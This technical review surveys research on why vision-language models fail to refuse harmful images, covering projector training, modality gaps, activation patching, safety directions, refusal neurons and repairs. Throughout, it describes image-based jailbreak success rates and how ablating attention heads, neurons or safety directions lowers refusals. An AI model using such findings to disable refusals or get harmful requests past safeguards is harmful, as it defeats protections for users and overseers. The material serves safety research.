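Harmful content that is readable in the encoder's output still has to get through the projector. A detector in the language backbone only needs the harm to be readable by a probe after projection. Refusal requires more because the backbone learned to refuse from text, so a photograph of a pistol has to affect it in much the same way as a written mention of one. Several studies attribute weak refusals of harmful pictures to a failure at the projector. Most of them compare pictures with text, however, which cannot show whether a probe trained on pictures would find the harm.

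### What caption training rewards

In LLaVA-style models, the first stage of training updates only the projector. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, write its objective as

L = −log P(caption | projected image vectors)

where P is the probability that the frozen backbone assigns to the right caption. The formula does not compare the visual tokens with the vectors of the caption's words. Two placements of a picture in the backbone's input space have the same loss if they make the caption equally likely.

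Suppose one direction in the input space makes the backbone likely to write "pistol" and a second makes it likely to refuse. A dangerous written request about a pistol activates both, so its position is (1, 1). If the projector places a photograph of a pistol at (1, 0), the backbone can caption it correctly without refusing. If the projector placed it at (1, 1) instead, and the backbone then began half its answers with an apology, the caption's probability would halve and the loss would rise by log 2, or about 0.69. Caption training could therefore push harmful pictures away from the region where the backbone refuses, although this remains a hypothesis.

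Later training on conversations about images could correct the placement, but Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* that the usual data contain few harmful examples.

In the example, a probe that reads the first coordinate would still find every pistol. LLaVA-1.5's projector outputs longer vectors than it receives, so it has room to keep all the information. A picture can fail to trigger a refusal even when the projector has lost no information.

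### The gap between image and text vectors

Visual tokens occupy a different region from word vectors. In *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026) compared random image and text tokens at the backbone's input in three open models. The average cosine similarity was 0.21 between tokens of the same kind and 0.02 between an image token and a text token. A linear probe separated the two kinds perfectly. In one version of LLaVA-1.5, Yang and colleagues found that the distances between image and text vectors were more than 30 times those between text vectors.

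These figures describe location and don't measure content. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) reports that visual tokens are already meaningfully arranged when they enter the backbone, with patches lying close to patches that show related things. A text token at that point lies mostly near variants of its spelling. The image has already passed through many encoder layers by then, while the text has not passed through any layers.

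The closest match for a visual token may be a word that the backbone has already processed in context. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on 15 vision-language models in *LatentLens*. For each visual token, they retrieved the five most similar text vectors and asked GPT-5 whether any of the corresponding words described the patch or something else in the picture. Averaged over models and layers, 32% of visual tokens had a fitting description when they searched the backbone's table of input word vectors, 24% when they searched the table the model uses to choose its output words, and 68% when they searched vectors of words inside complete sentences, taken from several layers. For example, a patch of a tall building matched "stories" in a sentence about a building with many stories.

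Visual tokens in the first layers were most similar to text representations from around layers 8 to 16, so comparing a picture and its caption at the same layer can make them look less alike than they are. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) finds that visual tokens move closer to text in the later layers if they enter as part of the input sequence, but stay apart from it if the model injects image features separately at each layer.

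When a visual token matches a fitting word in a late layer, this does not prove that the projector delivered the meaning. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) points out that the language model may have added it, and therefore compares visual tokens with input word vectors. But that comparison missed many meanings in the tests by Krojer and colleagues. Comparing tokens taken directly after the projector with contextual vectors avoids both problems.

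Yang and colleagues measured the gap in five open models and found that models with a wider gap tended to give a larger share of unsafe answers to harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.71. When they measured the gap right after projector training, the correlation was 0.78. With only five models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.88 to pass the usual 5% significance test, so these results are only suggestive.

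Their experiment is better evidence. They added a penalty to projector training, the average squared distance between every visual token and every word vector of the caption. This lowered the rate of unsafe answers from LLaVA-1.5 by up to 16.3%, without any safety data. Since the word vectors t do not change during this stage, the penalty for a visual token v splits into two parts:

average ‖v − t‖² = ‖v − mean(t)‖² + constant

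The penalty therefore pulls every patch of a picture towards the same point, the average of the caption's words, rather than matching a pistol's patch with the word "pistol". Only the caption loss keeps the patches distinct. The main test used harmful written requests accompanied by related pictures. A smaller gap made the backbone better at refusing these requests when a picture was present, but this does not show that the backbone recognised harm in the picture.

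### Three diagnoses of missed harm

Xu and colleagues tested harmful pictures more directly. They collected 20,531 images of things such as guns, blood and pornography and had LLaVA-NeXT write a caption for each. They then gave models either the picture or its caption and asked for a description of the harmful content. The table shows how often two of the models refused or otherwise gave a harmless answer, in per cent:

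| Content | LLaVA-1.6, caption | LLaVA-1.6, picture | Qwen-VL-Chat, caption | Qwen-VL-Chat, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | 51.94 | 1.95 | 86.90 | 5.72 |
| Knife | 43.06 | 1.22 | 88.73 | 5.40 |
| Pornography | 26.78 | 1.05 | 70.64 | 4.23 |
| Blood | 11.72 | 0.56 | 33.86 | 1.46 |

The models refused captions about as often as their language backbones had before visual training. That training left the safety behaviour for text intact, but images rarely triggered it.

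Xu and colleagues located the layers where words of apology gain more probability than any other words. At these layers, they compared the average hidden state of a picture's tokens with that of its caption's tokens. The cosine similarity was clearly lower than the similarity CLIP assigns to the same pairs. They conclude that the layers responsible for refusals cannot correctly capture what the picture means.

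The low similarity is weak support for this conclusion, because cosine similarities from two different networks have no common scale and the comparison uses the same layer for picture and caption. The captions are also evidence against the idea that the harmful content was lost. LLaVA-NeXT, which is another name for LLaVA-1.6, generated them, so a model of the same family described these pictures well enough for the descriptions to trigger refusals. The relevant content must have passed through that model's projector in a form its backbone could describe.

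In *Risk Awareness Injection*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in individual visual tokens. They took the input vectors of words such as "violence" and "pornography" from Qwen2-VL and called their span an unsafe subspace. They then tracked the cosine similarity between visual tokens and these words across layers on two benchmarks of image-based attacks. The similarity was lower when an attack succeeded than when the model refused. This difference was small in the first layers and grew with depth, and the similarity fell below zero in the middle layers. Wang and colleagues infer that the projector places the tokens too far from the unsafe words and that the risk signal then fades.

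However, they compared successful attacks with failed ones rather than harmful pictures with harmless ones, and the two groups may also differ in picture style or request wording. The reference vectors also work poorly for deeper layers, because the hidden state of a written word moves away from its input vector too. Plotting the same curve for the written word "violence" would show how much of the fall is specific to images. Krojer and colleagues found that input word vectors described fewer than 20% of visual tokens in models built on Qwen2, whereas contextual vectors described most of them. Qwen2-VL belongs to the same family.

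In *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) based a third diagnosis on the last token of the prompt in Llama 3.2 Vision with 11 billion parameters. They compared this token's hidden states between paired requests, averaging the cosine similarity over 100 pairs of harmless requests and over 100 pairs of one harmless and one harmful request. For text, the two averages began to differ at about layer 9, and the difference was largest near layer 20. When the harm was in an image, they found no significant difference in layers 9 to 20. They conclude that the layers that detect harmful text remain inactive for harmful images.

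Average cosine similarity can miss a signal that a linear probe would easily detect. Suppose every hidden state has a norm of 20, and one of its entries is +1 for harmful pictures and −1 for harmless ones. This entry adds 1 to the dot product for two harmless pictures and subtracts 1 for a harmful and a harmless picture. That changes the cosine similarity by 2/400, or 0.005, which would be almost invisible in a plot. But if the entry varies little for other reasons, a linear probe on it separates the pictures almost perfectly.

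A text token's hidden state can also contain the class of an ordinary picture when overall similarity does not reveal it. In *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?*, de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) showed the model Ministral 3 3B nine labelled pictures from three classes and asked for the class of a tenth. At the text token where the model had to answer, they compared the tenth picture's hidden state with the average for each class. This comparison did little better than guessing when it used all dimensions, but at layer 16 it was right about 90% of the time when it used only a small subspace learned from other classification tasks.

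In Llama 3.2 Vision, harmful pictures changed the last token much less than harmful words did, but that token may still have carried some trace of the harm. The result also does not describe visual tokens, because this model uses cross-attention and has none in its text sequence.

### What the repairs prove

If a change to the hidden states restores refusals, information about the harm may already have been present but in the wrong place. That depends on whether the harm was in the picture or in the text, and on whether the change itself supplied the information.

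Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, obtained one of the largest improvements. Their main test set, VLSafe, pairs 1,110 malicious requests with harmless pictures. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 gave these shares of unsafe answers:

| Input | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.91% |
| Request and written caption | 5.52% |
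| Request and blank image | 56.87% |
| Request and noisy picture | 57.21% |
| Request and original picture | 61.53% |

A blank image did almost as much damage as a real photograph, so the content of the picture was not the main cause. Liu and colleagues assume that any image shifts the hidden states away from those the backbone knows from text. They estimate this shift with a blank or otherwise meaningless image and remove it at the last token:

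h(corrected) = h(original) + α · (h(text only) − h(blank))

With a separate correction for each request, the share of unsafe answers fell from 61.53% to 3.15%, and accuracy on school science questions fell from 68.03% to 66.14%.

This success is less surprising given the formula. If the photograph and the blank image shift the state by about the same amount, h(original) and h(blank) nearly cancel. With α = 1, the corrected state is then close to h(text only), the state in which the model already refused almost every request. The experiment shows that the presence of an image can suppress a refusal and that reversing the shift restores it. It cannot show where harm in a picture is readable, because the pictures were harmless. If the picture were harmful and the request innocent, h(text only) would contain no sign of harm for the correction to restore.

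*VLM-Guard* (2025) describes a related effect in the same LLaVA model. Harmful requests succeeded in 15% of cases without an image and in 34% with a blank one. In a two-dimensional plot, harmful and harmless requests were largely separate without the image but overlapped when it was added. The fix derives a safety direction from 64 harmful and 64 harmless text requests, then strengthens the component along that direction in the hidden states of requests that seem harmful. This reduced the success rate with the blank image to 6%.

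The method uses the same text-derived direction to decide which requests seem harmful. If it selects them correctly, harmful and harmless requests must still be distinguishable after the blank image is added, and the plot merely fails to show the relevant direction. But the main comparison measures only attack success and fluency, and a model that also refused harmless requests could do well on both. On a second benchmark, where the instructions require both the text and the picture, attack success fell from 72% to 6%. A simple safety reminder in the prompt lowered it to 10%, so most of the improvement did not require moving any hidden states.

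In one experiment, Xu and colleagues tried to repair the model's response to harmful pictures by adding the average hidden state of the harmful caption to every visual token. Refusals increased, most of all when they did this at the layers where apologies emerge. However, the caption presents the harm in a form the backbone already responds to, so the same addition might produce a refusal even for a photograph of a teacup. If so, the experiment reveals little about what the visual tokens originally contained.

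Their training method, text-guided alignment, rewards the model when a picture's hidden states resemble those of its caption at every layer. A separate retrieval system also supplies a related text for each picture. With Mistral-7B as the backbone, refusals rose to 30.83% for guns (the backbone alone refused 52.46% of the corresponding captions), 29.42% for knives (45.91%), 20.65% for pornography (27.45%) and 9.48% for blood (12.31%). The trained model therefore refused pictures about 59% to 77% as often as the backbone refused their captions.

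The training pictures included little harmful material and no safety labels, so the model probably did not first learn to recognise guns or blood during this training. It is more plausible that the encoder already represented them. But the second stage updated all parameters, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the projector. The retrieved texts may also have helped, since the collection included 5,000 harmful ones, but the model was safer than LLaVA-1.5 even without them.

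Risk Awareness Injection changes visual tokens without training. At the backbone's first layer, it selects tokens v whose cosine similarity s with an unsafe word vector u exceeds a threshold, and adds

s · u / ‖u‖

for each such word. On one benchmark of attacks, the average success rate fell from 49.42% to 3.62% for LLaVA-1.6. Changing only 0.5–1% of the visual tokens was enough in tests on Qwen2-VL.

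This amounts to writing "violence" faintly into part of the picture, so the backbone's reaction is not surprising. The selection step is more informative, because if unsafe pictures were no closer to the unsafe words than ordinary ones, the method would alter both or neither. Yet scores on ordinary visual tasks hardly changed, with Qwen3-VL going from 60.1 to 59.9 on one benchmark. This suggests that a weak trace of harm is already readable right after the projector, even with word vectors that were never fitted to pictures. The trace may come partly from harmful words printed in the test images.

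The strongest evidence about the visual tokens comes from a repair that leaves them unchanged. Li and colleagues kept all the model's weights fixed and trained a short sequence of artificial token vectors, called a textual security tensor, which they placed between the image and the user's text. Their 1,000 training examples included 400 harmful images with refusals as the target answers, and 400 harmless images with similarly worded questions that the model was meant to answer as before.

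| Model | Unsafe requests refused, before | After | Harmless requests refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 24.84% | 81.89% | 0.50% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 18.95% | 65.56% | 1.75% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.70% | 51.98% | 1.50% |

In LLaVA-1.5, the learned vectors cannot have added information about harm to the visual tokens, because they come after the image. If the model now refuses because of the picture, the projector must already have passed on enough information to recognise the harm, and the backbone only needed a prompt to act on it. The improvement extended to kinds of harm absent from the training data, such as political content and privacy violations.

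It is unclear whether the model refuses because of the picture. When Li and colleagues left out the contrast set of harmless pictures with similar wording, the tensors learned to react to the wording, and the models refused at least 90% of those harmless examples. With the contrast set included, wording alone was no longer enough to separate harmful examples from harmless ones. But the set came from CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so a model could distinguish them from harmful photographs by their blur. The low rates of wrongful refusal were measured on ordinary pictures with ordinary questions. A decisive test would pair the suspicious question with an ordinary, sharp photograph of something harmless.

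Li and colleagues also found that, in layers 9 to 20, both this tensor and a version added to the image changed the last token's hidden state more for harmful inputs than for harmless ones. These layers overlap with those that separate harmful text from harmless text, which they take as evidence that the tensors activate the same mechanism. Two different mechanisms could occupy the same layers, although *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) found a shared direction for text and image evidence in other models.

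### What image-trained probes find

For ordinary content, researchers have compared directions learned from pictures with directions taken from text. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) averaged the visual tokens at several layers of LLaVA-NeXT's backbone and trained linear probes to predict each image's ImageNet class. The probes did about as well as classifiers trained on the outputs of modern image encoders. The published figure is an average over all classes, with no separate result for weapons.

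Rajaram and colleagues then tested whether such directions affect the model's answers. They subtracted the average hidden state for one class from that for another and added the difference to all of a picture's visual tokens. When they pushed a photograph of hay bales towards "pizza", for example, the model described a picnic. Directions derived from the written class names, using either the output word vectors or the hidden states that the names produce in the backbone, did no better than random ones.

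The classes were readable from the visual tokens, and changing the tokens along directions derived from images changed the answer, but the corresponding text directions were useless for steering. This is nearly a counterexample to the idea that low similarity to text means the content was lost, though a direction that fails to steer might still work as a probe. An unsafe direction derived from words could still miss harmful images that a probe trained on images would find.

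The absolute size of a cosine similarity is also a poor guide to whether it is informative. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries typically have a similarity of about 0.016, positive or negative. Real hidden states are less random, but a similarity of 0.05 can be informative if harmful images consistently reach it and harmless ones do not.

The backbone can also concentrate content into fewer dimensions without making it more readable overall. De Senneville and colleagues measured how many dimensions of the visual tokens help separate classes of ordinary pictures. The effective number fell from 32 at the backbone's input to about 10 at layer 15. Accuracy using all dimensions was no higher at layer 15 than at the input, but accuracy using only the best ten had risen by 4 points. A detector restricted to a few directions could therefore first pick up content at a later layer than a probe that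 uses the whole hidden state.

Part of this compression depended on comparisons between the pictures in the prompt, so it may be weaker when a user uploads only one. The small subspace still helped the model recognize harm. In one task, the model had to learn from two examples per class whether an image and request were harmful. Removing the subspace from the hidden states at layer 16 lowered accuracy from 63% to 46%, and strengthening it raised accuracy to 69%.

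Zhang and colleagues' probes on visual tokens provide more direct evidence on harm, but they may have detected the photographs' source instead. Using the matched pairs proposed for the encoder would solve this problem. A researcher could train one probe on the encoder's output and another on the projector's, then use the same pictures to test a direction derived from harmful and harmless captions. If both probes did equally well but the caption direction failed, the projector would have kept the information about harm in a form that safety behaviour learned from text might not respond to. If only the probe on the projector's output failed, the projector would have removed that information or made it harder to read.

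## How the language model turns a seen hazard into a safety verdict

After the projector passes on a hazard in readable form, the language backbone still has to connect it with the request. Many models fail at this step. They can identify an apple as mouldy but, in a separate run with the same picture, judge "Can I eat this?" to be a safe question. To locate these failures, researchers copy hidden states from one run to another, disable parts of the network and check whether the answer changes.

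### Pairs that differ in one detail

The most detailed experiments of this kind come from *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, which studies situational harm in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Its benchmark, SSU-Bench, pairs nearly identical inputs that have opposite safety labels. In each of the 57 text pairs, only one word of the request changes. With a photograph of a cliff edge, "Can I stand behind the railing?" is safe and "Can I stand beyond the railing?" is not. In each of the 60 image pairs, only one small region of the image changes, such as a traffic light turning red or a crack appearing in a helmet.

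The researchers made the unsafe images with a generative editor, which also altered pixels outside the intended edit. They pasted only the edited region into the safe image, so the two images are identical everywhere else. The median edited region covers 2.65% of the image. Two annotators checked that every image and every request is harmless on its own.

The models had to answer "Yes" if the image and request were safe together and "No" if they were not. The scores ℓ that a model gives these two words determine its verdict:

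P(safe) = σ(ℓ(Yes) − ℓ(No))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A pair counts as correct if P(safe) is above 0.5 for the safe input and below 0.5 for the unsafe one. In a separate run, the model answers a perception question about the edited detail, such as "Is the traffic light red?"

| Out of 60 image pairs | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 | Gemma-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
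| Perception question correct for both images | 51 | 48 | 48 |
| Safety verdict correct for both images | 28 | 15 | 23 |
| Unsafe image judged safe | 24 | 39 | 15 |
| Of these, perception question correct for the unsafe image | 19 | 30 | 12 |

Together, the models judged 78 unsafe images to be safe, and in 61 of these cases they answered the perception question correctly. The correct answer for an unsafe image is always "Yes", but a tendency to agree explains few of these correct answers, because in 54 of the 61 cases the model also correctly answered "No" for the safe image.

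However, the perception question names the hazard, so a correct answer shows only that the backbone can extract the detail from the visual tokens when the question points to it. The model might not have noticed the hazard unprompted. Some wrong verdicts were also near misses. P(safe) ranked the safe images above the unsafe ones with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.83, much better than the number of correct pairs suggests.

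Other benchmarks show that models perceive some hazards more reliably than others. In *EgoSafe* (2026), which uses first-person recordings, InternVL 3.5 scored 81.35 for describing scenes but only 52.92 for reasoning about their safety, a gap similar to the one in SSU-Bench. But *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) reports that models often overlook inconspicuous household hazards. In scenes with minor risks, Qwen3-VL-30B omitted a relevant object 65.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 did so 48.0% of the time. A better connection between image and request would not help with hazards the model overlooks.

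### Copying hidden states from one run to another

The researchers use activation patching to locate the verdict inside the network. They run the model on the safe input of a pair and save its hidden states. They then run it on the unsafe input, but replace the hidden state of one or more tokens at one layer with the saved state and let the remaining layers run as usual. If P(safe) rises, the copied state contained something that the model uses for its verdict.

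The recovery measures how far the verdict moves:

R = (P(patched) − P(unsafe)) / (P(safe input) − P(unsafe))

The three terms are the values of P(safe) in the patched, unsafe and safe runs. Suppose a model assigns a P(safe) of 0.95 to the safe crossing and 0.05 to the crossing with the red light. If copying one hidden state raises the second value to 0.50, the recovery is (0.50 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05) = 0.5. A recovery of 0 means the copied state made no difference, and a recovery of 1 means the unsafe input gets the same P(safe) as the safe one.

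Copying works best when the two inputs align token by token, which is why the pairs are so similar. The usual alternative is to disturb an input with random noise. Adding noise to the visual tokens of unsafe images changed the verdict for only 28 of the 66 pairs the models had judged correctly, and even in those cases the noise would not have replaced a red light with a green one.

The main patching results cover only correctly judged pairs, because the other pairs have no clear change of verdict to recover. The results therefore describe how the models reach a correct verdict.

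### From the image to the final token

The verdict depends on three groups of tokens in turn. In the early layers, it depends on the detail that differs between the paired inputs. Copying the changed word in the first layers restores the safe verdict almost completely, with a peak recovery of 0.99 to 1.02. For image pairs, copying the visual tokens of the edited region gives an average recovery of 0.34 to 0.57, compared with at most 0.02 for the same number of random visual tokens.

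Copying all visual tokens gives 0.79 to 0.90, so some of the information lies outside the edited region. Copying only the tokens outside it gives 0.30 to 0.42, although the pixels there are identical in both pictures. The encoder, and perhaps the first layers of the backbone, must have spread information about the hazard to other parts of the image. A detector that reads single patches could therefore respond to a patch of empty road because there is a red light above it.

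In the middle layers, the verdict depends on the text after the image (the request and the formatting tokens that follow it). This text is the same for both images of a pair, so its hidden states can differ only because of information from the visual tokens. Copying these hidden states gives a peak recovery of 0.59 to 0.94 for image pairs.

The verdict then depends mainly on the final token. Copying this token's hidden state has almost no effect in earlier layers (recovery of 0.01 to 0.03), but from a certain layer on, it restores the verdict almost completely (0.91 to 0.96). The researchers call the first layer where average recovery exceeds 0.5 the handoff layer.

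| Model | Layers | Handoff layer, text pairs | Handoff layer, image pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 45 | 44 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28 | 19 | 18 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 26 | 26 |

The handoff happens after 54–70% of the layers, and at nearly the same layer whether a word or the image changes. In 153 of 160 pairs, it comes within one layer of the model's average. Its relative depth hardly depends on model size, ranging from 69% to 72% across three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and from 47% to 54% across two sizes of Gemma-3.

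Blocking attention between groups of tokens confirms this route. When the final token cannot attend to the visual tokens at any layer, at least 92% of the difference between the safe and unsafe verdicts remains. Only 24–56% remains when the text tokens after the image cannot attend to the visual tokens in a group of four, six or eight neighbouring layers, depending on the model. The final token therefore gets its information about the hazard mostly through the text tokens rather than directly from the image.

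This route is not specific to safety. When the models answer a perception question about the same images, the final token takes over at layers 44, 20 and 26, almost exactly where it does for the safety verdict. These models seem to assemble short answers of any kind at the handoff layer.

The verdict can also become readable before it affects the answer. In Gemma-3, a linear probe on the final token predicted the verdict for image pairs with an AUROC above 0.9 from layer 20, but copying that token did not change the answer until layer 26. This may also be why probes in the four-way test described earlier could read the combination of scene and request from the last token after only about a third of Qwen3-VL-8B's layers.

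### One direction for words and pictures

The researchers next tested whether the final token represents danger from a word in the same way as danger from a picture. At each layer, they computed the difference of class means, Δ, which points from the final token's unsafe states to its safe ones. They left out the pair they were testing.

Adding Δ to the final token of an unsafe input at about the handoff layer or later changed the verdict to safe, while random directions of the same length recovered at most 5%. A direction computed only from image pairs also changed the verdicts of text pairs, and one computed only from text pairs changed the verdicts of image pairs. At the handoff layer, these two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.92, about as high as the similarity between directions computed from two random halves of the same set.

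This transfer rules out the simple explanation that the direction computed from image pairs reflects traces of the image editor. The unsafe region in an image pair always comes from an edited picture, but the two inputs of a text pair share the same photograph, so editing traces could not separate them.

To test whether Δ represents safety or just the word "Yes", the researchers reversed the instruction for Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma-3 so that "Yes" meant unsafe. Adding the original Δ at the handoff layer still pushed the models towards the safe verdict, now "No", in all 65 pairs for Qwen2.5-VL and in 45 of 47 for Gemma-3. A few layers later, the same direction pushed them towards the word "Yes" instead. The models thus first represent whether the input is safe and then convert this into an answer. InternVL3 could not follow the reversed instruction well enough for the test.

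The models also depend on this direction. Removing it in the five layers around the handoff left at most 28% of the difference between the two verdicts, while removing the direction for "Yes" versus "No" left nearly all of that difference. On MSSBench, whose photographs are not edited versions of each other, the direction from SSU-Bench predicted the models' verdicts with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99.

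That figure measures how well the probe matches the model's answers. Scored against the correct labels of the SSU-Bench image pairs, the probe at the last layer reached only 0.77 to 0.84, within 0.03 of the scores for the models' own answers. A monitor built on this direction would therefore mostly repeat the model's mistakes.

The direction had a weaker effect when the models answered requests normally, without an instruction to judge safety. Pushing the hidden states towards "unsafe" by twice the direction's length raised the share of answers with a warning from 42–53% to 60–82%, compared with 46–48% for random directions. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL called a photograph excellent for a camera advertisement before the change, and warned about an identity card in the picture after it. Half of the 120 images for each model were the safe versions, and the published figures combine both halves.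 They show that the direction makes models more cautious, but not whether the added warnings were about the unsafe images.

### Where seen hazards disappear

To study failures, the researchers selected 59 cases in which a model perceived the hazard in the unsafe image but judged both images of the pair safe. They measured how far the hidden states move along the direction for correctly judged pairs when the unsafe image replaces the safe one. A value of 1 equals the average movement in correctly judged pairs.

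| Movement in the 59 missed cases | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 | Gemma-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited image region, safety question | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Text after the image, safety question | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Text after the image, perception question | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Final token, safety question | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

By the same method, correctly judged pairs score only 0.55 to 0.62 for the edited region, because each pair is excluded when computing the direction used to score it. The visual tokens therefore represent the missed hazards at least as strongly as the recognised ones. The signal is lost between the image and the text after it, but most of it reaches that text when the question is about the hazard itself.

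The text tokens also attend less to the edited region in these cases. In Qwen2.5-VL, the median region received 0.54 times its proportional share of attention, compared with 1.00 in correctly judged pairs. The hazards were no smaller or further from the centre of the picture than in those pairs. In two of the models, the same region also received less attention in the safe image, which suggests that attention depends more on the scene and the request than on the danger.

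If too little information about the hazard reaches the text, strengthening that connection should help. The researchers computed how far each visual token would push the text after the image towards "unsafe" if the attention heads drew only on that token. They selected the top 10% of tokens and multiplied the attention they receive from this text by 32, before normalizing all attention weights to sum to 1. If attention to the image had been uniform, the selected tokens would now get about 78% of it (3.2/(3.2 + 0.9) = 0.78).

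This recovered 32 of the 59 missed hazards and raised the number of correctly judged pairs from 66 to 93 out of 180. It also caused 15 false alarms among 142 safe images that the models had judged correctly. The same change in later layers recovered only one hazard, as expected if the text takes in the image before the handoff.

Part of the improvement is not specific to the hazard, though. Boosting the same number of random tokens recovered about 14 hazards on average, and moving the decision threshold alone recovered 18 with 12 false alarms. AUROC rose only slightly, from 0.83 to 0.87 in Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.79 to 0.80 in Gemma-3. The method makes the models more likely to answer "unsafe" in general, as well as better at telling safe from unsafe.

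On MSSBench, the same settings raised the number of pairs InternVL3 judged correctly from 72 to 187 out of 600, with smaller relative gains for the other two models. Even then, all three models misjudged more than half the pairs.

### The neurons behind refusals

In all of these results, the model was told to give a verdict. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* instead measures refusals in ten models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. It looks for individual neurons (single numbers inside a layer) whose activity at the last token of the prompt makes the model refuse.

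A probe first selects neurons that behave differently when the model refuses a harmful input and when it answers a harmless one. The researchers then set each selected neuron to its average value for safe inputs and check whether this lowers the probability of a refusal more than doing the same to control neurons. Because other neurons can compensate for one that is switched off, they repeat the search twice with the neurons already found switched off. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they found 76, 22 and 7 neurons in the three rounds.

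For harmful text, the search found 48 to 130 neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the candidates on average. Silencing them reduced refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points on requests similar to those used in the search and by 2 to 21 points on a different set. The models' general abilities barely changed.

For images, the researchers paired every picture with the same neutral request for the steps of the activity it shows. This search found 0 to 9 neurons per model, which sometimes had a large effect on similar pictures. Silencing one neuron in Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered refusals on such pictures by 40 points but had no effect on pictures from other sources. The search had apparently found a feature of the image collection it used, which is plausible because 82.5% of the harmful images came from one dataset, BeaverTails-V, while the safe ones came from ordinary photo collections.

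No single neuron passed the test in either GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking or Gemma-4-31B. GLM refused only 5.7% of the harmful pictures, so there was little refusal to explain. But Gemma refused more than 90%, and its lack of a passing neuron is the clearest evidence that a model can react to harmful images through many neurons with small individual effects.

Harmful images seem to trigger refusals partly through the same neurons as harmful text, even though a search that uses images does not find those neurons. When harmful images accompanied the neutral request, silencing the neurons found with text lowered refusals by about 20 points on average. Silencing the neurons found with images raised refusals in some models and lowered them in others.

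It is less clear what these neurons do. The search measures the probability that an answer begins with a typical refusal phrase, so it may find neurons that produce the phrase rather than the decision to refuse. The fall in refusals, as judged by GPT-4o, ranged from 0.09 times the fall in standard refusal phrases in Qwen3.5-9B, which mostly stopped using the phrases but still declined, to 1.88 times in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking.

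The paper also counts the directions involved. The researchers found the directions v that best separate harmful from safe inputs, removed the first k of them from the hidden states, and measured how much the refusal rate fell:

h′ = h − Σ (h · vᵢ) vᵢ, for i = 1 to k

The contrast mentioned earlier, 5 directions for text and at least 50 for images, comes from this test. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the only model with published results for random directions, give it less support than the numbers suggest. The table shows changes in the refusal rate in percentage points:

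| Directions removed | Text | Images | Images, random directions | Images, difference from random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −30 | −5 | −25 |
| 5 | −5 | −33 | −11 | −22 |
| 50 | −6 | −53 | −25 | −28 |
| 100 | −7 | −43 | −16 | −27 |

For images, a single direction accounts for 30 of the 53 points. After subtracting the effect of random directions, one direction has almost as large an effect as fifty. For text, the effect levels off early, at only 5 to 7 points, so these directions explain little of the model's refusals.

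Qwen3-VL-2B fits the paper's conclusion better. Its refusals of harmful images fell by 7 points after removing 5 directions and by 42 after removing 50. Without random directions for comparison, we can't tell how much of this drop is specific to safety. The researchers point out that they examined only the language backbone and cannot separate safety from the general variety of visual content. Representing fifty kinds of harmless scene might also take many directions.

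The neuron paper also concludes from its behavioural tests that refusal depends mainly on the text of the request. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*. Adding a blank image to text requests clearly changed the willingness to refuse in 17 of their 22 model settings, towards more refusals in 10 and fewer in 7. The choice of requests probably explains much of the disagreement, because the neuron paper kept only requests that at least eight of its ten models refused as plain text, which left little room for an image to increase refusals. The blank-image effect can arise even when the image follows the request. The image cannot alter the request's hidden states in that case, so it must act on later tokens. This agrees with SSU-Bench on where the answer forms, but a blank image contains no hazard for the model to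 recognise.

### Do safety checks come before understanding?

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) instead place the safety mechanism near the beginning of the backbone. In *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, they studied MiniGPT-v2, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, three older models with about 7 billion parameters. They removed one attention head at a time and measured how much this changed the last layer's hidden states for 100 harmful inputs that the model had refused. They then excluded heads that mattered just as much for ordinary questions about photographs. Of the remaining heads, most of the ten with the largest effect were in the earlier layers.

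Removing the top five heads made the models answer many requests they had refused. The increase was 59% for LLaVA-1.5 and 67% for MiniGPT-v2, and the average of 47% across the three models implies only about 15% for Qwen-VL. But the test counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, even a confused one. Damage to an early head also affects every later layer, so removing random early heads would be an important comparison. The models rarely refused to begin with (LLaVA-1.5 answered 97.86% of the harmful requests in one benchmark), so the experiment concerns the mechanism behind those few refusals.

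Wang and colleagues plotted the last token's hidden state at several layers using t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points in two dimensions so that close neighbours tend to stay together. In MiniGPT-v2, harmful and harmless inputs overlapped in the early layers, formed separate groups around layer 15 of 32, and mixed again near the end. They conclude that the model checks for safety before it fully understands the input, and later fails to express what it has understood.

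The plots cannot support this conclusion because the two groups come from different datasets. The harmful inputs include typed lists of instructions on a white background, while the harmless ones include school science questions and everyday photographs. A model that distinguishes types of task would separate the two groups even if it did not represent harm. De Senneville and colleagues found that classes of ordinary pictures also become concentrated in few dimensions in the middle layers.

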